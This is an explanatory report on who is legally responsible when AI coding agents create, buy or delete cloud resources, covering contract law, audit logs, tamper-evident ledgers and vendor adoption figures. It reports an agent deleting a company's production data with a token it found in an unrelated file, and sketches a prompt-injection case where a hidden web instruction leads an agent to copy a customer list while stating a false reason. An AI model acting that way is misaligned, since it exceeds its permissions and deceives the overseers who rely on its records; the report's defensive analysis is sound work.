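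The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025), from the UN's commission on international trade law, is more explicit, though it doesn't bind anyone until a state enacts it. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for deciding who is treated as having taken an automated system's action. That agreement can be part of a platform's rules if both parties have accepted them, so Stripe could write such a rule for every provider and user in its protocol. Without an agreement, the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

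UNCITRAL's guide lists factors for deciding to whom an agent's actions are attributed, including who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. If the developer used a coding agent in her own account, these factors point to her or the salon. On a platform such as Replit, they may point to both the user and the platform, because the user benefits from the database while the platform controls the settings and is Neon's customer. An operation can be attributed to a person who did not know about it, and an unexpected result alone does not prevent attribution.

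The guide also separates attribution from liability, and the model law does not affect any claim the user may have against the company that supplied the system. The 2 a.m. purchase could count as the developer's in her dealings with the database provider, and she could still have a good claim against the maker of the agent.

### When the agent buys the wrong thing

In Cloudflare's demonstration, the agent registered a different domain from the one the prompt asked for, which makes it a useful test of section 10 of UETA, on errors. One rule in that section helps a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's machine, if the machine gave her no chance to correct it. That rule may not apply here, because the agent made the mistake. Another rule depends on whether the buyer and seller had agreed on a procedure for catching mistakes, such as confirmation by a person. If nothing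 in section 10 fits, the contract and the ordinary law of mistake govern the dispute.

Under UNCITRAL's article 8, which is optional for states, the other side can't rely on an automated action if the party using the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that this party did not expect it. The second condition would probably defeat an attempt to get out of the domain purchase, because an order for superseal.cc looks ordinary to the company selling it.

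An agent that orders 400 databases overnight for one salon is a better candidate. The provider might be expected to notice that a salon doesn't need that many. But a provider that advertises to agent platforms could reply that the order didn't look odd because its customers routinely create databases in large numbers, and its marketing would support that defence.

The PocketOS deletion would be hard to fit under article 8, even if a court treated it as an action in performance of the hosting contract. PocketOS did not expect the deletion, but Railway's API received a valid request with nothing to indicate that it was unexpected. A "production" environment label might have changed this if Railway's systems had checked it before deleting.

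Agency law, which governs people who act for others, gives the developer another reason to check quickly. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that someone who knowingly accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act may be treated as having authorised it. If the developer discovers the wrong domain and puts the salon's site on it anyway, she will struggle to reject the bill later. Claiming a database that an agent created anonymously could likewise count as approving its creation, if she knew what she was claiming.

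### What the providers' terms do

Contracts decide much of what the statutes leave open. The AWS Customer Agreement, for example, makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, whether or not the customer authorised it, unless AWS's breach of the agreement caused the problem. Under a term like that, the customer generally owes the same charges whether a person, a script or an agent created the server. To dispute them, the account holder has to show that the provider broke the agreement or that the term is unenforceable.

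Proskauer found that makers' terms for early agent products generally disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and required the user to cover claims arising from its use. A salon's developer could therefore be responsible to the database provider under one contract and unable to recover from the agent's maker under another. Frankfurt Kurnit expects businesses to ask vendors for compensation if an agent acts without authority, and vendors to insist on human oversight in return. Large customers can negotiate for a compensation clause, but a person paying $20 a month for a coding tool has little chance of getting one.

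Terms bind only people who have agreed to them, which causes a problem when an agent accepts them instead of the developer. US courts sometimes refuse to enforce online terms that a website has hidden from its users. If an agent passes Stripe's "--accept-tos" option on its own initiative, the terms were visible to the agent but never shown to the developer. A provider would argue that she chose the agent and gave it access to the tool, while she would argue that she never had notice of the terms. Frankfurt Kurnit says the question of notice and consent is unsettled.

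Anonymous accounts are harder still. FBT Gibbons' *Contracting by Agent* argues that many apparent problems of contract formation are really problems of identity and authority, and that the analysis is unstable if nobody can show who acted and with whose permission. An unclaimed database at Neon presumably has a user, but until that user claims it, Neon may be unable to name the person its terms are supposed to bind.

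Businesses may eventually get standard clauses for automated contracting. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have drafted *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* with UNCITRAL's collaboration. In May 2026 it was still a working draft, and the European Law Institute's governing bodies had not approved it. Even finished terms would apply only where both companies adopted them.

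### What courts have left open

Commentators disagree about the law less than they appear to. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* says there is no serious dispute that AI agents are not legal persons and that responsibility therefore belongs to people or companies. Frankfurt Kurnit calls the question of who is responsible unsettled. Both can be right, because ruling out the agent still leaves four parties that could be responsible.

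California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law would apply to both a coding platform and its customer, but a plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim to hold either of them liable.

The decided cases come from other kinds of business. A Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for what its chatbot told a customer about fares, and rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a California court allowed discrimination claims to proceed against the supplier of software that screened job applicants, on the theory that the supplier had acted as the employers' agent. A supplier may therefore share responsibility with its customer, although screening applicants is closer to doing an employer's job than renting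 it a database is.

The US appeals ruling closest to this issue concerns an AI shopping assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity under a federal law against unauthorised computer access over the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can shop in a user's Amazon account. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted a temporary ban on the assistant. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* calls it the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users can legally access online platforms. The court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

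The result depended on where the software ran. As National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains, the browser on the user's own computer contacted Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only received screenshots and sent back instructions. The court therefore found, on the evidence so far, that the user had accessed Amazon with the assistant's help. A coding agent on the developer's laptop looks similar, but if an app-building platform's own servers send requests to a cloud provider, a court might decide that the platform, rather than the user, gained access. The ruling was preliminary and did not concern contracts or damage.

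No court appears to have decided whether a cloud sign-up by a language-model agent binds the person it works for, or whether that person has accepted terms that only the agent processed. It also seems unsettled who pays when an agent deletes data with a key it found by itself. Until courts rule on such cases, the provider's terms will probably settle most disputes, because few customers will find it worth suing over deleted data.

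### Binding rules: the EU and cloud customer checks

The EU AI Act is binding, but the part relevant here applies to "high-risk" systems. Providers must design these systems to log events automatically and to let people oversee and stop them. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and deployers must assign oversight to competent people. An amending law in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

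A coding agent that builds a booking app is not high-risk under these categories, however many databases it creates. An agent used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure could be, so a large cloud provider may have to consider the Act even though a salon does not. Companies object to the cost of compliance, but for cloud resources the more basic objection is that the Act classifies systems by their use, and a general-purpose agent can make a serious deletion while being used for something nobody thought to list.

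In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring US providers of cloud infrastructure to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers do the same. The rule would also cover free and trial offerings. Anonymous temporary accounts would be hard to reconcile with it, because a provider can't tell whether a customer is foreign without asking who the customer is.

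The proposal is not in force. It rested on two presidential orders, one of which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department did not issue a final version in 2024 or 2025. Critics objected that providers would have to collect identity documents from many harmless customers at considerable cost, while a determined criminal could use a stolen identity or a provider in another country. The proposed rule would also identify the account holder rather than the agent, so the verified customer for a database in Replit's organisation at Neon would be Replit.

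### Voluntary standards and research proposals

The other proposals are voluntary. Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, published in January 2026, asks organisations to assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make named people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and give users the information they need to use agents responsibly. The organisation deploying the agent would do most of this work. In the salon's case, somebody would decide before the agent started which actions need approval and who gives it. Approvals are the weak point, because the named person may approve actions without reading them.

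The US National Institute of Standards and Technology began work on agent identity in February 2026 with a concept paper, asking how organisations could identify and authorise AI agents using existing standards for software. Any resulting guidance would be voluntary, though large buyers often write such guidance into their contracts. An identity standard would help a provider find out whose agent made a request, but it would not give the provider a reason to refuse a bad request from a properly identified agent.

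AIUC-1 is a standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that works on insurance for AI agents. An agent's vendor applies for certification and undergoes an audit and technical tests. The requirements cover security, safety and reliability, among other areas, and include logging and assigning people to be accountable for failures. AIUC-1 could help with the duty to pay, which most technical standards don't address, because an insurer has a reason to check what it insures. But the company benefits if its standard spreads. A certificate for a coding agent would also provide no information about the customer's files, one of which contained the token at PocketOS.

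*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses real-time monitoring, activity logs, and identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes shared systems that can tie an agent's actions to a person or company, shape how agents interact with others, and detect and undo harmful actions. Under such a scheme, the salon's agent would present an identifier when it created a test branch, and the database provider could use that identifier to find someone to ask before deleting the branch or billing for another year.

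Agent platforms would have to issue the identifiers and cloud providers would have to check them. The main objection is that someone who runs an agent on their own machine can omit the identifier and make the agent's requests look like those of an ordinary script. Providers could refuse requests without an identifier, but they would then block many ordinary scripts too. Privacy is also a problem, because detailed logs of an agent's actions would show what its user wanted. Chan, Ezell and colleagues discuss both difficulties, and warn that monitoring could concentrate power in the companies that do it.

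Reid and colleagues focus more on who can act, and divide deployments of several agents into three tiers. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent, as a web agency does with its own coding agents, and can stop them all. Under federated governance, several organisations share a set of rules. The Stripe protocol resembles this, and its rules would be a natural place to decide in advance who revokes a credential, preserves the records and contacts the user after a failure. In open environments, no common authority exists, so an agency whose agent deals with an unknown company's agent may have nobody to contact.

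Assigning roles beforehand takes little effort and would have helped Crane, who was still waiting for a clear answer about recovery after 30 hours. It works only among organisations that have agreed to the rules, and it doesn't ensure that the person responsible will respond on a weekend. The framework makes no policy recommendations and doesn't commit the Australian government to anything.

Blycha and colleagues propose closing the gap by registering agents. An independent registry would record each agent as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. Machine-readable legal terms would be attached to the agent, and software would check its actions against them in real time. They also argue that organisations should admit only registered agents to their systems. If cloud providers did so, an anonymous agent could no longer open even a 60-minute account.

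This would make the responsible party much easier to find. It would also require governments to run or recognise registries, lawyers and programmers to translate obligations into code, and providers to turn away unregistered customers. Blycha and colleagues say the framework's limits include drafting, participants outside it and a lack of testing in practice. The benefit seems doubtful for a salon with one database and a named account holder. It would be greater when an agent hires other agents across several companies, because an injured party today might not know whom to sue.

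## Audit trails: what records can show about an agent's actions

Someone investigating why a database disappeared will usually start with the provider's audit trail, a time-ordered record of who requested what, with which credential and with what result. These records work well for questions about an account, but questions about an agent are harder to answer because much of what matters happened before the request reached the provider.

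### One entry in a cloud log

Suppose the salon's developer keeps the booking app's database on AWS, and her coding agent created it by typing a command on her laptop. CloudTrail, AWS's logging service, would record something like this (simplified, with invented values):

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 October 2026, 14:02:11 | When the caller made the request |
| Account | 1111-2222-3333 | The account that now contains the database |
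| Identity | DeveloperRole, "developer-session" | The role behind the credential, and the login session that used it |
| Source address | 203.0.113.7 | The internet address that sent the request |
| Software | aws-cli | The sending program, as it described itself |
| Action | CreateDBInstance | What the caller asked AWS to do |
| Request details | "salon-bookings", 20 GB | The settings the caller chose |
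| Result | Creating | AWS accepted the request |
| Request ID | 8f2c-41d7 | A label that distinguishes this request from all others |

This would settle many billing disputes, because the salon could show when the database appeared, in which account and at what size. It would be much less useful to someone investigating the agent.

Because the agent used the developer's own credential, the entry doesn't show which of them made the request. The software field doesn't distinguish them either, because both would use AWS's command-line tool and programs fill in that field themselves. *AuditLog*, Google Cloud's documentation for the equivalent entries, warns that Google doesn't authenticate this information.

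The entry also has no field for the instruction that led to the request. An instruction such as "Build me a booking app" stays in the coding tool's chat history. The entry doesn't identify the agent's version either. A version identifier would have to cover at least the model, the coding tool and its standing instructions, since a change to any of them can change what the agent does.

The rule that allowed the request is missing too. A role can have several policies, and someone may have edited them since. Google's entries give more detail, listing the permission Google checked and whether the caller had it. If the caller was using temporary extra rights from Google's Privileged Access Manager, the entries also include an identifier for that grant. Without that identifier, an investigator still has to look up the policies as they stood that afternoon.

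### Marks that identify agents

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft now mark some agent activity in their logs, but each mark has a different trigger.

AWS marks requests that arrive through its own tool servers, which use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The agent sends a tool call to the server, and the server sends the matching request to an AWS service. In AWS's sample log entry for such a request, an extra "invokedBy" field contains "aws-mcp.amazonaws.com", and the same value replaces the source address and the software name. The server uses the developer's own credentials, as AWS explains elsewhere, so the identity field still shows her role.

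AWS adds this mark itself, so callers can't forge it. The mark proves that the request came through one of AWS's tool servers. That is good evidence that an agent made the request, though a person could presumably write an ordinary script that calls the server. Customers can also run their own tool servers and have them tag sessions as "AI", but that tag is only as trustworthy as the server's code.

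An unmarked request may still come from an agent. AWS warns that coding agents can also run commands or scripts, which go straight to the service with the developer's credentials and without the mark. The agent that created "salon-bookings" did this. Marked entries can also be missing, because AWS classes requests from its tool servers as "data events", which customers have to choose to log.

Google's log format has a "callerAgent" field, which Google sets when the caller is an agent. The field has no contents, so it can't be used to identify the agent, its version or its owner. Google Cloud doesn't explain in the format's documentation how it determines that a caller is an agent. Customers can also find requests to Google's MCP servers by searching for service names that end in "/mcp".

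Agent Identity, another Google product, provides stronger evidence. It gives each agent on certain Google hosting services its own identity, and Google Cloud says that when the agent acts for a user, the logs show both the agent and the user. An agent on the developer's laptop doesn't get such an identity. The identity is tied to the hosting resource rather than a version of the code. If she deletes a hosted agent and deploys the same code again, the new copy gets a new identity, and she could presumably change an agent's code and keep the old identity.

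Microsoft marks agent activity in the logs of Entra ID, its identity service. Each record has an "agentType" value, and Microsoft says any value except "notAgentic" means an agent was involved. The record can also identify the agent's blueprint, a template that many agents may share. These logs cover sign-ins and changes to identities, such as the creation of a user account for an agent. An investigator would have to match them with another record to learn which database an agent created after signing in.

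The value "notAgentic" means the identity is a standard user or application. If the salon's agent signs in with the developer's own login, the log will show an ordinary person. Even correct values are easy to overlook at first. Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* says customers' existing alerts and monitoring rules don't recognise the new values.

### Joining four records

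An investigator can recover some of the missing context by joining records from different systems. Suppose that the agent had instead created the database through AWS's tool server, after the developer signed in with OAuth. Four records would then be relevant:

| Record | Who keeps it | Useful contents | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's instruction | The coding tool | "Build me a booking app", 14:00 | Conversation number |
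| The agent's tool call | AWS's tool server | An exact copy of what the agent sent, 14:02 | Tool session and sign-in session |
| The identity service's record | AWS Sign-in | Her consent, and the token AWS gave the coding tool | Sign-in session |
| The provider's log | CloudTrail | The creation of "salon-bookings", 14:02 | Sign-in session |

The investigator can search the provider's log for the database's name and find the sign-in session's identifier. AWS puts the same identifier in its records of OAuth sign-ins and in the context of requests made with the resulting token. The identity service's record shows who gave consent and which client software received the token. A search for tool calls from the same session should find the request for "salon-bookings".

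The evidence is weakest for linking a tool call to the instruction that led to it. Unless the coding tool saved AWS's session identifier with the conversation, the investigator has to match the session to the conversation by time. Even a saved identifier may not single out one instruction, because a sign-in session can cover a whole day's work. If the developer asked for a booking app at 14:00 and a stock list at 14:01, the identifier connects the database to her and her coding tool, but not to a particular request.

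A task number would solve this if every system copied it. A company that runs its own tool server can put the number in the name of each AWS session, and AWS records that name when the session opens and in later requests. AWS's sample code uses the fixed name "mcp-server-session", so a company that kept that name would give every task the same label.

Logs from different companies can sometimes be linked. Google Cloud's *Example logs for Workload Identity Federation* shows a caller exchanging a Microsoft Azure token for a Google one. Google's log entry contains both the caller's Azure identifier and the Google identity the caller received, so someone with access to both companies' logs could follow the caller from one cloud to the other.

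An action is even harder to trace if the agent shares a key with other agents or works through a platform's account. Neon's log for a Replit database would presumably lead only to Replit, so the salon would need Replit's help to trace the action further. Investigating the PocketOS deletion would also have required records from several companies. Railway's log could identify the token and the volume, but only a record of the agent's earlier steps could show that the agent had found the token in an unrelated file.

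A smaller obstacle is that CloudTrail's files aren't in any particular order, according to AWS, so the investigator has to sort the entries by time. The name of a tool in the log can also differ from the name the coding tool shows, which makes searching by name harder.

### Complete, unaltered and independent records

A record is complete if it includes every relevant action in the period it covers. It is unaltered if nobody has changed or removed an entry since it was written. It is independent if whoever keeps it has no stake in what it shows. These qualities are easy to confuse because people tend to call any good log "reliable".

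Completeness and protection from alteration are separate qualities of a log. If a developer prints a log and locks the printout in a drawer, the printout stays unaltered, but the log may have been incomplete when she printed it. A hosting company's log may include every request the company received, yet an employee could edit it.

How independent a log is also depends on what is in dispute. Railway's log would be fairly independent evidence of what Cursor's agent requested, since Railway didn't make the agent. But if the dispute were about whether Railway's API behaved properly, the log would come from one of the parties.

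### Hash chains and signatures

Hash chaining makes changes to a log detectable. The hash, or fingerprint, of some data changes if anybody alters the data even slightly. In a chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it. If $e_1$, $e_2$ and $e_3$ are three entries and $H$ computes a fingerprint, then:

$$h_1 = H(e_1), \quad h_2 = H(e_2, h_1), \quad h_3 = H(e_3, h_2)$$

Here is a chain for one afternoon, with invented four-character fingerprints (real ones are much longer):

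| Entry | Action | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02, create database "salon-bookings" | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:20, delete column "phone" | 7c1e | b093 |
| 3 | 14:31, create branch "test-1" | b093 | 2fd8 |

Suppose somebody changes entry 2 to "add column" to hide the deletion. Entry 2's fingerprint is no longer b093, so it doesn't match the value stored in entry 3. Removing entry 2 instead leaves entry 3 pointing to a fingerprint that no entry has. To hide the edit, the forger has to recompute the fingerprints of entries 2 and 3, which takes a computer almost no time.

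Signatures make it harder to rewrite the log undetected. The system that writes the log signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. An outsider who recomputes the fingerprints can't sign the new entries, but an operator that controls both the log and the secret key can. Even then, if the salon had saved the fingerprint 2fd8 on Friday evening, it could show on Monday that the chain had changed.

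That saved fingerprint also lets a checker detect deletions from the end of the chain. Without it, someone could delete entry 3 and leave a valid chain of two entries.

Neither method can prove that the log was complete. If the agent used another token at 14:25 to copy every customer's phone number, and nobody logged it, entries 1 to 3 would still match and every signature would be valid. A false entry can also have a valid signature, because a signature proves only which key signed the text. To look for omissions, the investigator needs a second source, such as the provider's current list of databases. Comparing that list with the log would expose a database with no entry, but probably not one created and deleted between checks.

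### A ledger that customers can check themselves

Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that an ordinary log is good enough for finding software faults but inadequate in a dispute, because it is "written, stored and displayed by the same party whose behaviour it evidences". A customer who asks whether the system really blocked an action gets the answer from the company whose system is in question.

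Their wider argument is that older controls don't suit agents, which may exist for only one task, choose their own actions and often start work without anyone registering them. They derive five "primitives" from questions a company has to answer:

- Discovery: does the company know that this agent exists?
- Identity: can the agent prove what it is?
- Governance: may it take this action?
- Attestation: can an outsider check what happened?
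- Supply chain: what is the agent made of, and has any part of it changed?

They argue that each is necessary because the others can't replace it. For example, the control system can't identify, refuse or record an agent that never contacts it.

Oswal and Cadeddu work for Aurite AI, which is building a product based on this design. Before acting, the agent requests permission from the product over a connection that proves the agent's identity. The product checks the customer's policy, returns a decision and writes it to a chained ledger, signed with a key specific to that customer. The customer can export the records and verify them with a separate tool, without relying on Aurite's systems.

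The ledger fills one of the gaps in the salon's log entry. Each record points to the version of the action's definition that applied at the time, so later edits don't change what the record means. The ledger doesn't identify which version of the agent acted. That is a supply-chain question, and Aurite's tools for answering it aren't yet connected to the system that authorises actions. If someone had secretly replaced part of the agent the day before, the ledger would accurately record the agent's permitted actions but wouldn't show that the agent had been compromised.

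The ledger also records decisions before the agent acts on them. An entry showing that the salon's agent had permission to delete a branch doesn't prove that it deleted the branch, or that it deleted only that branch. An investigator still needs the provider's log to check what the agent deleted.

Oswal and Cadeddu report other weaknesses. An operator with access to the database and the signing keys could rewrite the history, and only someone with an earlier export could detect the change. Their completeness check could once give false reassurance. They now require every export to state the period it covers, and the check must return "false" if it can't tell whether the record is complete. Another component, meant to verify records, verified nothing for fifty days while reporting that it was ready.

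Signing also takes time. If the agent has to wait for the system to sign each record, requests queue up. The system can instead save the decision, let the agent proceed and sign the record shortly afterwards, but somebody could then alter the record before it is signed.

Oswal and Cadeddu say their paper is not an evaluation. The system runs in a small number of private pilots, and they report no measurements of how often it caught a harmful action or resolved a dispute. They say that four of the five primitives are built, though their status table lists discovery, one of the four, as partial. Their argument about evidence doesn't depend on the product, and seems right for disputes between companies. They accept that simpler checks are enough if an agent has a short, fixed list of actions and no outsider will ever need convincing. But a business like PocketOS may not know it needs evidence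 that will convince outsiders until after the deletion.

### Recording the intention along with the request

He and Yu (2026), in *OpenKedge*, propose recording why an agent made a change as well as what it changed. An agent using their protocol, published in April, can't call a cloud service directly. Suppose the salon's agent wants to shut down a server it thinks nobody uses:

1. The agent submits an intent, a structured statement of the result it wants.
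2. OpenKedge collects context, such as which other systems depend on the server.
3. A policy engine approves the intent, rejects it or passes it to a person.
4. If the engine approves, OpenKedge writes an "execution contract" that specifies the permitted action, the exact resource and an expiry time.
5. OpenKedge obtains a temporary AWS credential limited to those terms and uses it to make the change.
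6. It links the records of all these steps with hashes, forming what He and Yu call an Intent-to-Execution Evidence Chain.

A narrow credential makes the record more useful. If the credential permits only the shutdown of one server, the request can't differ much from what was approved. With an ordinary developer key, the agent could get approval to shut down one server and then delete another.

The chain also includes the rules that the policy engine applied. He and Yu's example rule blocks an agent from changing a business's opening status if the owner changed it within the past hour and the agent's trust score is below 0.8. If the salon's owner marks it open and an agent with a score of 0.7 tries to mark it closed twenty minutes later, the engine blocks the change. The record would contain the rule, the twenty-minute gap and the agent's score. An investigator could see from these that an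 agent with a score of 0.9 would have got past this rule.

The trial on AWS was a simulation. In one scenario, an agent proposed shutting down a server it thought was unused, although other systems depended on it. In another, an agent proposed reducing a cluster's capacity during peak traffic. OpenKedge rejected both proposals before sending any request that would have made a change. He and Yu say the evidence chain let them reconstruct the decisions in every scenario.

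He and Yu also submitted 10,000 proposals at once and repeated the same workload, which produced identical contracts and logs each time. Checking a proposal against the policies took 11 milliseconds on average, and the system handled up to 3,200 changes a second. They don't state whether the 11 milliseconds include collecting live data from AWS or creating the temporary credential, either of which could take longer.

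These results suggest that the design can work without being slow. They are weak evidence about real use, because He and Yu chose the scenarios and don't report how often valid requests were rejected. People also have to write the policies, so dangers they didn't foresee may get through. The trial didn't include an attempt to falsify the evidence chain. He and Yu assume that the log and the policy engine are trustworthy, and they don't address tampering by administrators. Their chain therefore doesn't provide the independence that Oswal and Cadeddu want.

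He and Yu also claim that no change can happen without leaving a verifiable record. But the chain, like a policy-as-code check, covers only requests that go through it.

### Reasons, privacy and volume

The agent's language model writes the intent in such a record, and that text may not describe the real cause of the request. Suppose the salon's agent reads a web page on which an attacker has hidden an instruction to copy the customer list into a new database. The agent might submit the intent "create a backup", and the policy engine might approve it. The chain would then preserve a false reason, correctly linked to everything that followed. He and Yu expect attackers to take over agents' reasoning sometimes, and they sensibly rely on the narrow credential to limit the damage, but they didn't test whether stated intents match real causes.

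The material the agent read is better evidence of why it acted than the agent's own explanation. If the coding tool saved the web page, the investigator can find the hidden instruction. She can also run the agent several times with the page and several times without it, and compare what it does. The comparison can show that one cause is much more likely than another, but it can't establish what happened in the original run, because a model can respond differently to the same input and the vendor may have changed the model since then.

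Saving everything the agent read and sent creates a privacy problem. AWS's record of a tool call includes an exact copy of the request, and AWS's sample entry also contains the response. If the salon's agent looks up Friday's appointments through a tool logged this way, customers' names and phone numbers could end up in the log, which a different group of people may be able to read.

Google leaves private or very large details out of its log entries, which protects customers but can remove information an investigator needs. Oswal and Cadeddu's system also omits details when an agent attempts an action that nobody has defined. It refuses the action and records the parameters' names but not their values. An investigator could see that the agent tried to send a message with a "recipient" and a "body", but not who would have received it.

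Hash chains make the conflict worse, because deleting a customer's details from an old entry breaks the chain. One way around this is to store the private text separately and put only its fingerprint in the chain, so the salon can later delete the text without affecting the other entries. This works poorly for a phone number on its own, because someone could compute the fingerprints of all possible numbers and find the one that matches.

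Someone also has to read the logs. Google Cloud turns off the logs that record access to data through its MCP servers by default because they can get very large, and customers who turn them on may have to pay for them. AWS notes that an agent can make thousands of requests in seconds. One failure that concerns Reid and colleagues is oversight becoming overloaded before people can intervene. *InfraBench* used a language model for much of the log reading.

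Oswal and Cadeddu group similar entries, keeping one row for each type of undefined action in each organisation, because an agent that meets a refusal may try again so often that it fills the table. But a single row can't show the order of the attempts or what the agent did between them.

The salon could instead set alarms for deletions and changes to permissions, which should be rare enough that someone could read every alert. But these alarms would miss the harmless-looking commands that put data at risk in *InfraBench*.

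## What vendors' adoption figures count

The salon can use its own logs to find out how one database came to exist. Nobody outside a vendor can do that for a whole platform, so estimates of how much infrastructure agents create rely largely on telemetry, the usage data that a vendor collects from its own systems. Several vendors have published an agent-created share, the fraction of new resources in a stated period that a vendor attributes to AI agents. Their latest figures range from just over half to 97 per cent. The vendors count different things, so a higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that agents do more of the work.

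### The main claims

According to a chart in Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (January 2026), agents created 0.1 per cent of Neon's databases in October 2023 and 80 per cent in October 2025. Their share of branches rose from 0.1 to 97 per cent over the same period. The October 2024 values are 27 and 18 per cent. The higher one is probably for databases, since Databricks' chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, has said that agents created about 30 per cent of new databases in 2024. *How agentic software development will change databases*, a post by Pandis, Shamgunov and Xin that Databricks published on 30 March 2026, gives a later figure for Lakebase, a Databricks service that uses Neon's technology.

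PingCAP, which sells TiDB Cloud, made its claim around the start of 2026. Supabase, which sells Postgres databases with logins and file storage, made its own in June, when it announced new funding. The news report *Supabase doubles valuation to $10B in 8 months* quotes the claim from a blog post by Supabase's chief executive, Paul Copplestone. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, gives a more recent figure in its profile *Supabase*.

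The hosting company Vercel has given three adoption figures. The first appeared in its blog post *Agentic Infrastructure*, which Plushcap (2026), a site that summarises company blogs, dates to April. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, gave the second in June and repeated it in an interview, *Will Agents Surpass Humans?* (2026). Vercel later added the third, a September figure, to the original post.

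| Product | Announced | Wording | Unit | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neon | January 2026 | "AI agents now create 80% of databases" | Databases | October 2025 | Databricks |
| Neon | January 2026 | "AI agents create 97% of database branches" | Branches | October 2025 | Databricks |
| Lakebase | March 2026 | "roughly 4x more databases than human users" | Databases | "Now" | Pandis and colleagues |
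| TiDB Cloud | Early 2026 | "more than 90 percent of new daily TiDB Cloud clusters" | Clusters | "Today" | PingCAP |
| Supabase | June 2026 | Over 60% launched "by some sort of AI tool" | Databases | Apparently the past year | *Supabase doubles valuation to $10B in 8 months* |
| Supabase | Autumn 2026 | "roughly 70% of the 4–5M new databases" | Databases | Each month | Sacra |
| Vercel | April 2026 | "over 30% of deployments are initiated by coding agents" | Deployments | "Today" | Vercel |
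| Vercel | June 2026 | "more than 50% of deployments to Vercel" | Deployments | "Now" | *Will Agents Surpass Humans?* |
| Vercel | September 2026 | "more than 50%" | Deployments | September 2026 | Vercel |

### Units and definitions

Databricks says on its methodology page that it measures usage by the number of active customers and mostly covers the year to October 2025. The Neon chart instead counts databases and starts in 2023. The page doesn't explain how Databricks decided that an agent had created a database, so the 80 per cent could include databases that an app builder's ordinary code requests for every new project. A strict test wouldn't count those as created by agents.

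Databricks doesn't give the number of databases behind these percentages either. It writes that "the number of databases created by AI agents increased from 0.1% to 80%", but those figures are shares, so a reader can't tell whether agents created ten thousand databases or ten million.

Branches need to be counted separately from databases, because counting them as databases can raise the agents' share without any change in demand. The effect could be large, since Pandis and colleagues report that Lakebase projects average about 10 branches each, with some chains more than 500 branches deep.

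PingCAP counts clusters, TiDB Cloud's name for separate database systems that customers can create. When it writes about one of its customers, it counts "instances" and "tenants" instead. A tenant is isolated from other tenants but shares machines with them, so a million tenants require far fewer than a million servers.

Supabase's phrase "some sort of AI tool" covers more than agents. It could include an app builder's fixed code, or a coding assistant where a developer approved every command. Supabase's press release, *Announcing Multigres to scale Postgres for the largest workloads on the planet* (2026), instead says that "agents" deploy the majority of databases. Asplund, in *Supabase at $170M/year growing 221% YoY*, attributes the same 60 per cent to "AI coding agents". These different descriptions make it hard to compare the June figure with the later 70 per cent. Agents may have become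 more common on Supabase, or the definition may have changed. Sacra doesn't state where its number comes from.

Vercel counts deployments, each of which puts one version of a website or app online. It creates a preview address for every commit (a saved set of changes to the code). If the salon's agent commits twelve changes to the booking app, Vercel could record twelve deployments, although the salon still has one app and one database. The figure therefore measures how often agents publish code more than how many resources they create.

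These differences tend to disappear when other people repeat the numbers. VKTR, a trade publication, reports Rauch as saying that 30 per cent of *apps* on Vercel came from agents. SiliconANGLE's *Supabase raises $500M as AI coding tools drive ‘phenomenal’ growth* (2026) reports Copplestone as saying that apps such as Claude Code make up the bulk of Supabase's *user base*. An app can have hundreds of deployments and a user can have dozens of databases, so neither claim follows from the published shares. Databricks' own summary states that agents build 80 per cent of databases, without naming Neon, and SiliconANGLE (2026) opens its account of the finding the same way before naming Neon. SaaStr's *10 Interesting Learnings from Databricks’ State of AI Agents 2026* does name Neon but calls the change a "complete handoff" to agents, although people still created one in five databases there.

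### Vercel's starting point

In April, Vercel said that the agents' share of deployments was over 30 per cent, "up 1000% from six months ago". A 1000 per cent increase is an elevenfold rise, so the share in about October 2025 would have been roughly 2.7 per cent (30 ÷ 11). In June, Vercel said that the share had been below 3 per cent six months earlier (Tarre, 2026, *Vercel unveils agent tools as deployments turn AI-led*). The two statements are consistent, and together they imply that the share barely moved between October and December 2025 and then rose about tenfold by April.

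The 1000 per cent in the April statement might instead refer to the number of agent deployments rather than their share. Vercel's weekly deployments had doubled in three months, so suppose they rose from 100 to 200 over the six months. Agents would then account for 60 at the end and about 5.5 at the start, which makes the earlier share 5.5 per cent. That share would have had to fall by almost half in two months to be "below 3 per cent" in December, so the first reading seems more likely.

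The share very likely rose, since 30 per cent is far above both possible starting points, but the ambiguity affects the growth rate. The share would have grown elevenfold from 2.7 per cent, but only about five and a half times from 5.5 per cent. With such a small starting share, a few misclassified deployments can greatly change the percentage growth.

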